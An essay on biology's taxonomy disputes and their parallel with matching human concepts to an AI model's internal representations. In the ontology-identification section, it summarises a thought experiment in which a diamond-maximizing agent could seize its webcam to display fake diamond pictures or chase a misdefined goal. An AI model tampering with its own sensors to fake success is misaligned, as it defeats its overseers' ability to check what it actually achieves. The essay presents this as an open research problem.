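# Biology's taxonomy wars and the matching of human and AI concepts

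## Two classification problems: organisms and concepts

Taxonomy is the branch of biology that sorts organisms into named groups, such as birds, mammals or flowering plants, each of which is called a taxon. From the late 1950s to the 1980s, three schools of taxonomists disagreed, often bitterly, about what makes a taxon natural rather than just convenient. A similar question has since come up in artificial intelligence. When a machine has learned its own model of the world, which part of that model, if any, corresponds to a concept that people use?

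The dolphin illustrates the biological question. It has a streamlined body, flippers, a dorsal fin and a tail fin, and it lives in water, so people have often counted it and its relatives as fish. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* notes that the whale and the sturgeon once shared the name "royal fish". But whales, dolphins and porpoises descend from land-dwelling artiodactyls, the order of hoofed mammals that includes cattle and deer. Their hindlimbs dwindled and their forelimbs became flippers, which still contain arm bones, forearm bones and digits, as *Evolutionary genetics of flipper forelimb and hindlimb loss from limb development-related genes* describes. The dorsal fin and tail flukes are new structures, and there is no evidence of anything like them in the land-dwelling ancestors, according to *Form, function, and divergence of a generic fin shape in small cetaceans*.

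Zack Davis's essay *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* contrasts two categories for dolphins, one that includes salmon and sharks and one that includes monkeys and horses. Sorting by body shape and habitat produces the first, and sorting by mammary glands and the small bones of the middle ear produces the second. Both groupings are based on facts, and someone who uses either one need not be mistaken about any feature of the dolphin. If only one grouping is correct, something besides the list of features has to make it so.

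Taxonomists compare organisms on features called characters, and each form a character takes is a character state. The forelimb, for example, is a character whose states include leg, wing and flipper. Similarity that two organisms inherited from a common ancestor is called homology, and similarity that arose separately is called convergence. The bones in a dolphin's flipper are homologous with those in a horse's foreleg, while the dolphin's dorsal fin and the shark's are convergent.

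A clade, or monophyletic group, consists of an ancestor and all of its descendants. Mammals are a clade. A paraphyletic group has a common ancestor but leaves out some of the descendants, and many everyday categories are paraphyletic. "Whales" without dolphins is an example, because dolphins are more closely related to the other toothed whales than toothed whales are to baleen whales. The MIT Press Reader suggests that people leave dolphins out simply because they are too small. "Fish" is also paraphyletic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021) explains, a lungfish shares a more recent ancestor with a frog than with a pufferfish. A clade that included both the lungfish and the pufferfish would therefore also include frogs and all other four-limbed vertebrates, including dolphins.

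### The three schools

In the 1950s the established approach was evolutionary taxonomy, whose best-known advocates were Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson. They classified groups by descent and by how far each had diverged from its relatives, and relied on a specialist's long experience to judge which characters mattered. Simpson broke the work into eight steps, from selecting specimens to choosing names, but he expected the taxonomist to go through them "with a good deal of overlapping, jumping, and backtracking".

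Outsiders found traditional taxonomy hard to learn and harder to check. Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, traces the rival school of numerical taxonomy to three groups of researchers who worked independently and published its founding papers between June 1957 and July 1958. At the University of Kansas, Robert Sokal bet over lunch that he could classify organisms better with mathematics than his colleagues could by traditional means. His colleague C. D. Michener gave him data on 122 characters of 98 bee species, and the computed result slightly improved on Michener's own classification. The two men took a couple of years to notice that nothing in the calculation referred to evolution. In London, the microbiologist Peter Sneath had sorted thirty-eight strains of a bacterium into two broad groups and wondered whether they were separate species. Sneath (1986) recalled in *This Week's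 Citation Classic* that he read up on taxonomic theory and concluded "that there was very little logic in ...". The third group, A. J. Cain and G. A. Harrison at Oxford, came to the problem through work on land snails and fossil human skulls.

Sokal and Sneath then began working together. Their method was to record many characters, give each the same weight, compute the overall similarity of every pair of organisms, and let a clustering procedure form the groups. The similarity principle is also called phenetics, and its supporters pheneticists. The pheneticists had wide ambitions for it. *Numerical Taxonomy* (Sokal, 1966), an article in *Scientific American*, extended the method to fossils "and even imaginary organisms".

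The third school, cladistics, goes back to the German entomologist Willi Hennig, whose *Phylogenetic Systematics* (1966) argued that the system of descent should be the general reference system for all of biology. His followers concluded that every taxon above species must be a clade, so if birds descend from dinosaurs, birds are dinosaurs. Mayr coined the name "cladists" to mock them, and they adopted it.

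| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1950 | Hennig publishes an early version of his theory in German |
| 1957–58 | The founding papers of numerical taxonomy appear |
| 1961 | Simpson publishes *Principles of Animal Taxonomy* |
| 1963 | Sokal and Sneath publish *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy*, the school's manifesto |
| 1965 | Mayr gives the cladists their name |
| 1966 | Hennig's book appears in English |
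| 1973 | Sneath and Sokal publish a wholly reworked book, with methods for reconstructing descent |
| From the mid-1970s | Cladists argue among themselves over whether their diagrams show history or only a pattern of characters |
| 1988 | The philosopher David Hull publishes a history of the dispute, with a chapter called "Systematists at War" |

Cladists largely won the argument over which groups should have formal names, although Kranke (2024), in *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees*, warns against reducing the history to a simple story of battles and winners.

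### What each school wanted from a classification

Sneath held that a natural classification was the one that contained the most information, supported the most predictions and served the widest range of purposes. His reasoning was presumably that organisms grouped because they agree on a hundred characters will probably agree on another that nobody has examined yet. A group based on one conspicuous character, such as living in water, gives much weaker grounds for predicting other characters.

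Pheneticists doubted that biologists knew common ancestry well enough to base a classification on it, though they did not deny evolution. They wanted to finish classifying before drawing any conclusions about history. Kranke points out that reconstructing descent by numerical methods was also part of their programme, as a separate task.

The cladists wanted a classification to record history, and they argued that history can explain things that similarity cannot. Platypuses and mice have mammary glands, while birds and lizards do not, so the glands must have evolved after the mammal line split from the line leading to birds and lizards, and before the platypus line split from the other mammals. This inference works because mammals form a single branch of the tree. It would not work for "flying tetrapods", a group made up of birds and bats, because the group has two separate origins and no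 branch leads to it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the dominance of clades in modern biology partly to their usefulness in such explanations.

Mayr and Simpson wanted a classification to reflect both descent and divergence, which brought them into conflict with the cladists over where to place crocodiles, for example. Mayr accepted that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. He still placed them with lizards among the reptiles and gave birds a separate group of the same rank, because birds had acquired a cluster of new adaptations. Cladists rejected this because reptiles without birds are paraphyletic.

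Both sides agreed here on the shape of the evolutionary tree, so no new fossil would have settled the dispute. Mayr's classification doesn't show that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, while the cladists' doesn't show how much birds have changed.

### Finding a human concept inside a model

Much of modern AI consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers often train a network to predict part of its data, and the training adjusts those values until the predictions are good. The network encodes each input as a pattern of internal activations, which researchers call a representation. Any representation that leads to good predictions will do, so no internal variable has to stand for a tree, a person or a promise.

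An ontology is the set of concepts or variables that a person or an AI system uses to model the world. Ontology identification is the task of finding what in an AI system's model corresponds to a given human concept. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an undated article from an online reference work, explains the task through an imaginary program called the diamond maximizer. The program has unlimited computing power, and its only goal is to turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The example is deliberately easy. Human values are vague, but the amount of diamond seems to be crisply defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

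Even so, the designers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is. Or they may know this and still be unable to find carbon atoms in the program's model.

The second obstacle arises when one tries to give the goal to AIXI, a standard theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its observations. Each hypothesis is a computer program. If the agent has a webcam, its designers can interpret a program's output, which is a forecast of the webcam's signal, but not its internal workings. The program might contain a model of the room that is accurate to the atom, but the model's format is unknown, and no general rule can derive a count of diamonds from arbitrary code. Asking for pictures of diamonds does not help, because the agent could seize control of the webcam and show it pictures.

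Suppose the designers fix the format of the agent's hypotheses in advance. They know the physics of 1900, which includes atoms but not nuclei, and they allow only hypotheses that describe the universe as a collection of atoms. Each atom is a token with a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The designers can now define diamond within the model as type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens. The agent counts these tokens in each possible universe, weights the counts by probability, and picks the action with the highest expected total.

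This fails when the agent finds evidence of quantum physics. A human physicist would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and would keep counting. The agent has no such hypothesis. The simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the webcam shows. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe that contains this computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours as a result. Arbital calls the physicist's sensible adjustment "utility rebinding" and describes it as an open problem for which nobody had a candidate formula at the time of writing.

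Ordinary learning would probably cause the problem before new physics did. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about quarks.

A change of ontology also creates cases that the old definition didn't cover. Carbon-14 forms the same kind of bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so an agent that has just learned about neutrons must decide whether to count it as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person after coming to see persons as arrangements of cognitive parts. The answer depends partly on what one cares about, so the facts alone may not settle it.

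One reader commented on the article that the whole difficulty comes from the toy example, and that writing out a model of physics by hand and pointing to the diamonds in it is a dead end anyway. The reader argued that an agent that had learned from its perceptions what the word "programmer" refers to could use the same learning mechanism to adjust its beliefs about the word after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to definitions written by hand, which Arbital also rejects, but it seems weaker against the matching problem itself. If a system has learned something from examples labelled "diamond", somebody still has to find out whether it learned the concept of diamond or something else that went along with diamonds in the examples, such as a glittering stone in a ring.

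### How far the comparison goes

Sokal and Sneath thought in 1963 that methods like theirs were "equally applicable to concepts and entities other than organisms" (quoted in Sterner). They were not thinking of the insides of learned models, and Arbital's argument is based on physics rather than taxonomy. The comparison between the two problems is an inference from both literatures.

In both problems, the data allow far more groupings than anybody could want. Ten species can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and each is a real collection of organisms. There is no limit to the quantities one can compute from a neural network's activations. Many of those quantities may match the human word "diamond" on every example anyone has checked, yet give different results for carbon-14 or cut glass. Further examples will eliminate some candidates but won't provide a standard for choosing among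 the rest. Taxonomists had to bring their own standard, whether overall similarity, descent or a mixture, and people who search a model for a concept must do the same.

The AI case leaves less room for compromise. A biologist can use Mayr's grouping of reptiles for one purpose and the cladists' groups for another, but the diamond maximizer acts on whatever fits its definition of diamond. In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, a researcher who wants a model to report what it knows must decide which of the model's internal variables the question refers to.

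The tasks also differ because taxonomists sort whole organisms, whereas ontology identification means looking inside one system for the counterpart of something in another. The study of homology is a closer parallel from biology. In 1843 the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". The flipper a dolphin steers with and the foreleg a horse runs on are the same organ in this sense. Someone who looks for "diamond" in an AI system hopes to find the same concept in a different model, whatever form it takes there.

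Evolution explains what makes such a match true for organs. Two limbs correspond because both derive from a limb in a common ancestor, whether or not anyone has worked out the genealogy. Concepts may not share an ancestor in this way. A person's idea of diamond has no obvious ancestor in common with a variable in a network that learned from webcam images, and there may be no part of that network that corresponds to the word at all. A network that learned from human writing is a harder case, because it might be said to inherit its concepts from the writers. But Owen was matching organs sixteen years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, so anatomists could recognise at least some homologies without knowing what had produced them.

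## How numerical taxonomy groups organisms by overall similarity

Like Owen, the numerical taxonomists wanted to recognise natural likeness without first working out what had caused it. Owen relied on his trained eye, but Sokal and Sneath wanted a fixed procedure that would give the same groups whoever carried it out.

They distrusted expert judgment because taxonomists often classified the same organisms differently, and many could not explain how they had reached their results. West-Eberhard and Engel (2017), in *Charles D. Michener*, describe specialists who built classifications by intuition from long study and an extraordinary memory for specimens. Such a specialist might declare that the form of an insect's genitalia mattered more than the length of its wings, and outsiders had to take this on trust. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Sokal, he attacked this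 reliance on authority at the lunchtime seminar that led to his bet.

Sokal and Sneath also worried about circular reasoning. Biologists infer a group's evolution partly from how its members resemble one another, so a taxonomist who uses a theory about that evolution to classify the members is likely to arrive back at the same theory.

Sokal and Sneath's remedy was to put the steps of classification in a strict order, whereas Simpson had expected taxonomists to jump back and forth between them. Each step uses only the output of the one before, and a taxonomist who dislikes the result has to start again with other specimens, characters or formulas. Sterner and Lidgard (2014), in *The normative structure of mathematization in systematic biology*, compare numerical taxonomy with Mayr's earlier reforms. Mayr had also wanted explicit rules, but his relied on patterns of geographical variation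 that a person had to interpret, while Sokal and Sneath's were calculations that anybody could repeat without knowing the organisms.

### From specimens to a matrix

The taxonomist first chooses what to classify. Sokal and Sneath called these items operational taxonomic units, a term that microbiologists later took up. The USEARCH manual's *Operational Taxonomic Units (OTUs)* defines them as "the thing(s) being studied", which may be individual organisms, species or whole genera. The term is deliberately vague, and the calculation is the same in every case, so nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as a species.

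The taxonomist next makes a long list of characters. Sokal and Sneath's working definition of a "unit character" was a character that has two or more states and that the taxonomist cannot logically subdivide within the study. "Long red hair" would therefore become at least two characters, length and colour. They left out characters that follow logically from others, since listing both the radius and the diameter of an eye, for example, would record one fact twice. They also wanted only genetically determined characters, though Sterner finds it unclear how they meant to identify them.

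Every character on the list then gets the same weight. Sneath arrived at this idea after struggling for some time with how to weight characters. He concluded that a character seems important only because many others vary along with it. A backbone, for example, seems important in classifying animals because a skull, a spinal cord and many other features come with it. If the taxonomist records those features too, they already count towards the overall similarity, so the backbone needs no extra weight. Critics disputed this reasoning, but it gave the method a weighting rule that didn't depend on the taxonomist's judgement.

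Sokal and Sneath accepted that only a specialist in a group could define and describe its characters. The specialist's authority was supposed to end once the characters were in a table, or matrix, recording the state of each character in each unit.

The matrix below is a simplified example with ten invented characters. A 1 means the animal has the feature, and a 0 means it doesn't.

| Characters | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
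| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three animals share one feature. The crocodile and the bird share three more, which could include a four-chambered heart, and the bird alone has another six, which could include feathers. A real study would use many more features and would not choose them to produce a neat result.

### Measuring similarity

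A similarity coefficient turns two sets of character states into a single number. The simplest is the simple matching coefficient, the share of characters on which two units agree. If units *i* and *j* agree on *m* characters out of *n*, then

$$S_{ij} = \frac{m}{n}$$

For measurements such as wing length, exact agreement is rare, and taxonomists often use Euclidean distance instead. They treat each character as an axis and each organism as a point, and they calculate the straight-line distance between two points. If $x_{ik}$ is the value of character *k* in unit *i*, the distance is

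$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2}$$

With states of 0 and 1, each mismatch adds exactly 1 to the sum and each match adds nothing. The squared distance is then just the number of mismatches, so both measures rank the pairs in the same order. (With measurements, the result also depends on the scale of each axis.)

| Pair | Matches | Simple matching | Mismatches | Euclidean distance |
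| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lizard and crocodile | 7 | 0.7 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Crocodile and bird | 4 | 0.4 | 6 | 2.45 |
| Lizard and bird | 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.00 |

The lizard and the crocodile are the most similar pair, but six of their seven matches are features that both lack. Some coefficients, such as the Jaccard coefficient, leave out shared absences. It divides the number of features two units share by the number that at least one of them has. The crocodile and the bird then score 4 out of 10, and the lizard and the crocodile only 1 out of 4, so the crocodile's closest match is now the bird.

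Very different animals can lack the same thousand features, which seems a poor reason to group them. But what counts as an absence may depend on wording, since a taxonomist could record either "has teeth" or "is toothless". Swapping the labels 0 and 1 can change the Jaccard coefficient, which ignores shared absences, but it doesn't affect simple matching, which counts them. Two people following repeatable procedures can therefore get different groups from the same matrix if they use different coefficients.

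Pheneticists also used the correlation coefficient, which shows whether two organisms have their high and low values on the same characters. If one insect is twice as large as another in every measurement, the two are perfectly correlated, but the distance between them may be great. A taxonomist who prefers correlation in effect treats overall size as unimportant.

### From similarities to groups

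Taxonomists then use the numbers for all the pairs to form groups, usually by average linkage, also known as UPGMA ("unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean"). West-Eberhard and Engel trace this method to a 1958 paper by Sokal and Michener. The procedure starts with every unit in its own group. It merges the two closest groups, calculates the distance from the merged group to each of the others, and repeats these two steps until one group is left.

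The distance between two groups is the plain average over all pairs with one member in each, as the manual of PRIMER-e, a statistics package, explains. For groups *A* and *B* with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members,

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{n_A n_B} \sum_{i \in A} \sum_{j \in B} d_{ij}$$

"Unweighted" means that each original pair counts equally, however early or late its members joined their groups.

In the example, the distance between two animals is the number of mismatches between them. The lizard and the crocodile are closest, so they join at 3. The bird is 9 from the lizard and 6 from the crocodile, so it joins the pair at the average, 7.5.

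Other rules for measuring the distance between groups would change the heights at which they join. The bird would join at 6 if only the closest members counted, and at 9 if only the farthest did. The order of joining stays the same here, but it can change in larger studies. The closest-member rule tends to produce long chains, in which each unit resembles its neighbour but the two ends have little in common.

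The result is a branching diagram called a phenogram. To get groups from it, the taxonomist draws a horizontal line across it and treats each branch below the line as a group. A line at height 5 gives two groups, the bird alone and the lizard with the crocodile. A line at 8 puts all three together. The calculation produces the branches, but the taxonomist chooses the height of the line and so decides how different two genera or families should be.

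The phenogram loses some of the information in the original distances. The crocodile is closer to the bird than the lizard is, but in the phenogram both are 7.5 from the bird. Numerical taxonomists measure this loss by correlating the original distances with the heights at which the pairs join. In the example the correlation is about 0.87, where 1 would mean that nothing was lost.

The phenogram groups the lizard with the crocodile and keeps the bird apart, as Mayr did, but the method requires no judgement about the importance of flight or feathers. A height of 3 means three mismatches rather than a date of separation, so the phenogram is not a family tree. Cladists draw a different tree from the same matrix.

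### The bees

Michener and Sokal's study of 98 species of solitary bees was an early test of whether computed groups would make sense to a specialist. Sokal first had to invent a way to compute a classification. The two men then had to compare more than 4,600 pairs of species using only tabulating machines and mechanical calculators.

In their 1957 paper, Michener and Sokal concluded that the method "can be used to remove some of the subjective bias from taxonomy". The word "some" seems right, because Michener had supplied the characters and helped judge whether the new groups were better than his old ones. If expert judgment was unreliable, his approval was limited evidence for the method. But his preference for the computed classification still matters, because he was a leading expert on bees and had good reason to defend his earlier work.

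*Molecular phylogeny of the bee genus Hoplitis* (Sedivy, Dorn and Müller, 2013) merged *Penteriades*, a group that Michener and Sokal named in 1957, into an older group, *Proteriades*. This doesn't clearly count against numerical methods, because the same revision also absorbed *Acrosmia*, which Michener had named in 1947, before he worked with Sokal. Merging two groups also need not mean that either was a mistake, since their members may belong together at a higher level as well.

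In 1982 Osamu Tadauchi ran a similar comparison on Japanese bees of the genus *Andrena*, using 85 units, 130 characters of adult females and five clustering methods. He found 23 groups, which agreed considerably with the existing classification. The phenogram he computed from distances fitted both the original matrix and the existing classification much better than the one he computed from correlations.

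Numerical taxonomists wanted to replace existing classifications, so agreement with those classifications was an awkward test of their method. If the computed groups match a specialist's, the calculation may seem unnecessary, and if they differ, the specialist can say the calculation is wrong. Sokal and Sneath needed a test that did not depend on specialists, and they had a basis for one in their own theory.

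### Would other characters give the same groups?

A taxonomist can record only a small fraction of an organism's characters. Sokal and Sneath treated the recorded characters as a sample, much as a pollster treats a thousand voters. They wanted to estimate how closely the genomes of two organisms match, but at the time they could seldom observe genes directly. They thought that even a hundred characters would probably reflect no more than 15 percent of a genome, but that this would be enough if three hypotheses held.

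The "matches asymptote" hypothesis was that the measured similarity between two organisms settles toward a fixed value as the taxonomist compares more characters. If two organisms agree on 70 percent of all their characters, and the taxonomist draws characters independently and at random, an estimate from ten characters is typically off by about 14 percentage points. The typical error falls to about 5 points with a hundred characters and about 1.5 with a thousand.

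This is ordinary statistics, but numerical taxonomy also makes a riskier assumption, that different kinds of characters are samples of the same thing. Sokal and Sneath supported it with two hypotheses. The "nexus" hypothesis says that most genes affect several characters and most characters depend on several genes. The "nonspecificity" hypothesis says that no large class of genes affects only one kind of character or one part of the body. If both are true, classifying organisms by their heads or their legs, or as larvae or adults, should produce roughly the same groups.

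Suppose instead that two species of butterfly agree on 90 percent of their larval characters and 50 percent of their adult ones. This could easily happen if the caterpillars live in the same way and the adults do not. As more characters are recorded, larval similarity will settle at 0.9 and adult similarity at 0.5. Someone who studied only larvae or only adults would see a stable result and could not tell that the other set differed. Tadauchi's 130 characters all came from adult females, for example, so his results cannot show whether larvae would have given the same groups.

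Philip Kahl recorded the courtship behaviour of storks and used it to classify them. A later phenetic analysis of his records produced nearly the same classification, differing only in where it placed the black stork and two genera. Classifications computed from the birds' skeletons also agreed closely with those computed from courtship. Because bones and courtship displays have little obvious connection, this agreement is good evidence for nonspecificity, at least among storks. However, the stork family is small, and the result may not hold for animals whose young live quite differently from the adults.

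Mosquitoes, for example, live in water as larvae and fly as adults. In a study of the genus *Wyeomyia*, none of the trees computed from a single life stage matched the tree computed from all the characters. The study used cladistic methods, so it does not directly test phenetics, but it suggests that the characters themselves can cause the disagreement, whichever school's methods are used. Some of the mismatch may also be sampling error, because each stage supplies fewer characters than the full set.

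In 1978 the cladist Mary Mickevich tested whether phenetic or cladistic methods produced more stable classifications. She took nine data sets in which the same organisms had been scored on different classes of characters, such as larval and adult ones, or body form and the electrophoresis of proteins. She ran eight phenetic and cladistic methods on them and compared how well the classifications based on different classes of characters agreed. She reported that the cladistic methods did better. This was a serious challenge to the pheneticists, who had claimed stability as a virtue of their own approach.

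Sokal and his former student F. James Rohlf questioned the design and methods of Mickevich's study in 1980. Mickevich changed some of the methods and published new results, and a further reanalysis of her data followed. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, which Rohlf co-wrote, Sokal had thought such claims about stability unlikely to be true and checked them very carefully. Stability is hard to assess partly because there are several ways to measure how far two trees agree. A tree that contains very few groups has few opportunities to conflict with another tree, so a crude measure could make it look stable.

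In 1963, Sokal and Sneath believed that their hypotheses about genes were largely correct in most cases. Sterner judges that the argument they built on these hypotheses proved insufficient, but he sees no clear replacement for it, even though later taxonomists kept treating characters as a sample that should converge on one tree. When different kinds of characters disagree, pooling them does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how many of each kind the taxonomist records. The two imaginary butterflies have a similarity of 0.7 if the taxonomist records fifty larval and fifty adult characters, but 0.54 with ten larval and ninety adult characters.

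## Which characters count, and how much

Evolutionary taxonomists mostly attacked equal weighting for ignoring what biologists knew about evolution. The two imaginary butterflies illustrate a different problem. "Equal weight" has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as one character.

### Equal weights and Mayr's objection

Sneath presented equal weighting as part of a method that yields "objective groupings". He and Sokal argued for it because nobody had a rule for turning importance into a number, not because they thought all characters were equally important. If one specialist counts an insect's genitalia three times as heavily as its wings and another counts them ten times as heavily, neither can show where the number came from. Sokal and Sneath also thought that a classification for general use should not favour the characters that interest one kind of user. And a taxonomist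 who faces an unfamiliar group can't know which characters mark its main divisions before finding those divisions.

Mayr thought this discarded hard-won knowledge. Some characters are much better evidence of ancestry than others. Many unrelated cave animals have lost their eyes and colour, so blindness is a poor reason to think two cave fish are close relatives. A feather, with its shaft, barbs and interlocking hooks, is far less likely to have arisen twice. Darwin had similarly argued that the less a part has to do with an animal's special way of life, the more useful it tends to be for classification. On this view, the dolphin's streamlined body deserves little weight, because any fast swimmer needs one.

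Mayr also gave weight to characters for a separate reason, their significance in evolution, which is why he set birds apart from crocodiles. The two reasons can conflict. Among living animals only birds have feathers, so feathers deserve no weight in deciding whether birds are closer to crocodiles or to lizards, but they deserve a great deal as a measure of how far birds have diverged. A taxonomist who weights characters by "evolutionary importance" therefore has to say which kind of importance is meant.

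Pheneticists replied that Mayr's weights were circular, since he judged a character reliable partly by how well it marked out groups that he already accepted. The philosopher David Hull argued in 1967 that this was no vicious circle, because scientists often start with a rough hypothesis and use it to improve the evidence that will later correct it. Hull seems right that the procedure can work. It still gives two specialists who start from different rough groupings no guarantee of ending at the same one. (Some cladists later let a computer set the weights, according to how well each character fits a tree.)

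### One character or six?

Six of the ten characters in the invented matrix are features that only the bird has. Suppose they are feathers, wings, a keeled breastbone, hollow bones, fused hand bones and enlarged flight muscles. Another taxonomist examines the same three animals, decides that these six features are all parts of one adaptation, and records them as a single character, the flight complex, which reduces the list from ten characters to five.

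| Pair | Flight as six characters | Flight as one character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lizard and crocodile | 7 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| Crocodile and bird | 4 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Lizard and bird | 1 of 10 | 1 of 5 |

The first taxonomist groups the crocodile with the lizard, and the second groups it with the bird. Both use simple matching and give every character the same weight, and neither is wrong about any animal.

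A weighted version of the coefficient makes the hidden choice visible. Let $s_{ijk}$ be 1 if units *i* and *j* agree on character *k* and 0 if they don't, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that character. Then

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_{ijk}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary share of matches. Merging the six flight characters into one gives the same similarities as keeping all six with a weight of one-sixth each. Choosing how finely to divide an animal therefore also sets the weights, and a taxonomist who merges characters is weighting them, as Mayr did, without writing down a number.

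Leaving flight aside, the crocodile matches the bird on four characters and the lizard on one. Each flight character adds one match with the lizard, because the lizard and the crocodile both lack it. If the taxonomist records flight as one or two characters, the crocodile goes with the bird. Three characters produce a tie, and with four or more the crocodile goes with the lizard. Somebody who wanted the crocodile back with the bird could leave flight as six characters and divide the heart into more characters, such as the wall between the ventricles, the valves and the course of the main arteries.

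To settle what counts as one character, Sokal and Sneath defined a unit character as one that the taxonomist could not logically subdivide within the study. This rule favours counting the six flight characters separately, because nothing about feathers entails a keeled breastbone, and ostriches have feathers without the keel. But it also favours dividing the heart into several characters, and then the feathers, with no obvious place to stop. The limit has to come from the words "within the study", so it depends on how the taxonomist designs the study.

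The other half of their answer was to remove redundant characters, which works well for the radius and diameter of an eye, but other cases are harder. A taxonomist needs some chemistry to see that listing both red blood and the presence of haemoglobin in vertebrates would record one fact twice. A taxonomist also needs a view about evolution to say that the flight characters go together because natural selection favoured them together, and equal weighting was supposed to make such views unnecessary.

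Pheneticists also could not delete every character that varies with another. Sneath justified equal weights by arguing that a backbone gets its importance from the many features that come with it. If a taxonomist removes those features as redundant, the backbone counts as only one character among a hundred. Removing all correlated characters would destroy the groups themselves, because a cluster of similar organisms is just a set of characters that vary together. A pheneticist therefore has to keep correlations that reflect overall likeness and remove those that repeat a fact, but the matrix does not show which are which.

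The pheneticists' best defence was the size of the sample. If a study uses a hundred characters from all over the body, an error about one organ can do only limited damage. Suppose that, apart from flight, the crocodile matches the bird on 60 characters and the lizard on 45. The crocodile is then grouped with the bird whether flight counts as one character or six. This defence works well when the mistakes are scattered, with some organs divided too finely and others too coarsely. It is weaker when one cause has affected much of the body. Flight changed birds' bones, muscles, lungs and skin, so a longer list will contain more flight characters too. Suppose the bird's lead apart from flight is only 3 characters and flight counts as 6, so that the crocodile is grouped with the lizard. Recording ten times as many characters in the same proportions raises the lead to 30 and the flight characters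 to 60, which leaves the grouping unchanged.

### Characters that come from the description

Besides the problem of how to count features, some of the features may not be real. In *Character Analysis in Cladistics* (2009), the philosopher Rasmus Grønfeldt Winther warned taxonomists against reification, which here means mistaking a product of their own description for a real part of the organism. He argued that everyone who describes an animal has to abstract from it, and that no way of doing so is free of theory. He was writing about cladistics, but phenetic studies also need a list of characters.

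The human chin is a well-known example of a doubtful character. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that it is a product of the interaction between two growth fields in the jaw, not a separate trait. If they were right, a taxonomist who records the chin as "present or absent" is treating a by-product as a character, and should record the two growth patterns instead.

Even a real part can cause trouble, because the way a taxonomist records it can change which animals count as similar. Suppose one lizard has a red tail, another has a blue tail and a third has no tail. If the taxonomist records the tail as one character with three states (red, blue and absent), no two lizards match. If the taxonomist records the presence of a tail and its colour as separate characters, the red-tailed and blue-tailed lizards agree on one of the two. The third lizard differs from both in having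 no tail and has no tail colour to compare, so the two tailed lizards now count as more alike than either is like the third.

The Palaeontological Association's *Cladistic Characters* calls the selection and coding of characters the key stage of a cladistic analysis, and treats the rest as mathematics with "maybe some special pleading". It adds that pheneticists and evolutionary taxonomists must also delimit characters. Winther proposed criteria for telling robust characters from reified ones, and complained that philosophers had written much about building trees but very little about selecting and coding characters. His complaint is fair, because careful calculation cannot make up for badly chosen characters.

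### The ugly duckling theorem

Picking some characters and ignoring others may introduce a bias, but counting every property would not solve the problem. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that doing so makes all pairs of things equally similar.

The simplest proof treats every possible set of objects as a property, which an object has if it belongs to that set. The lizard, the crocodile and the bird alone form seven sets: three with one member, three with two, and one with all three. Any two of the animals share exactly two properties, because they are together only in the set of just those two and the set of all three.

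The proof for *n* objects is hardly longer. Choose any two of them, *a* and *b*, and count the sets that contain both. To build such a set, put in *a* and *b* and then go through the other *n* − 2 objects, deciding for each whether it is in or out. There are two options each time, so the number of sets is

$$\underbrace{2 \times 2 \times \cdots \times 2}_{n-2} = 2^{n-2}$$

The count does not depend on which two objects *a* and *b* are, so every pair shares the same number of properties, which is 256 for ten species. By the same reasoning, $2^{n-2}$ sets contain *a* but not *b*, $2^{n-2}$ contain *b* but not *a*, and $2^{n-2}$ contain neither, counting the empty set. Every pair therefore has a simple matching coefficient of 1/2 and a Jaccard coefficient of 1/3, so no pair is more similar than another by either measure.

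Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because, by this way of counting, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

The argument also works without treating arbitrary sets as properties. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* gives a version, closer to Watanabe's own, that starts with ordinary descriptions and combines them with "and", "or" and "not". Two characters, a four-chambered heart and feathers, are enough to illustrate it. The lizard has neither, the crocodile has only the heart, and the bird has both. Combining these characters gives a third, "has both or neither".

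| Character | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-chambered heart | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feathers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both or neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every pair now agrees on exactly one character out of three. In the full matrix, ten yes-or-no characters allow 1,024 complete descriptions of an animal, and combining these logically gives $2^{1024}$ characters, a number with 309 digits. Each pair agrees on exactly half of these characters.

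There is no logical reason to treat "heart" and "feathers" as basic characters and "both or neither" as an artificial one built from them. Somebody who started with "heart" and "both or neither" could define "feathers" as the state in which those two agree, and would think "feathers" the artificial one. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) brought the ugly duckling under one general theorem with Nelson Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

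### Goodman against similarity

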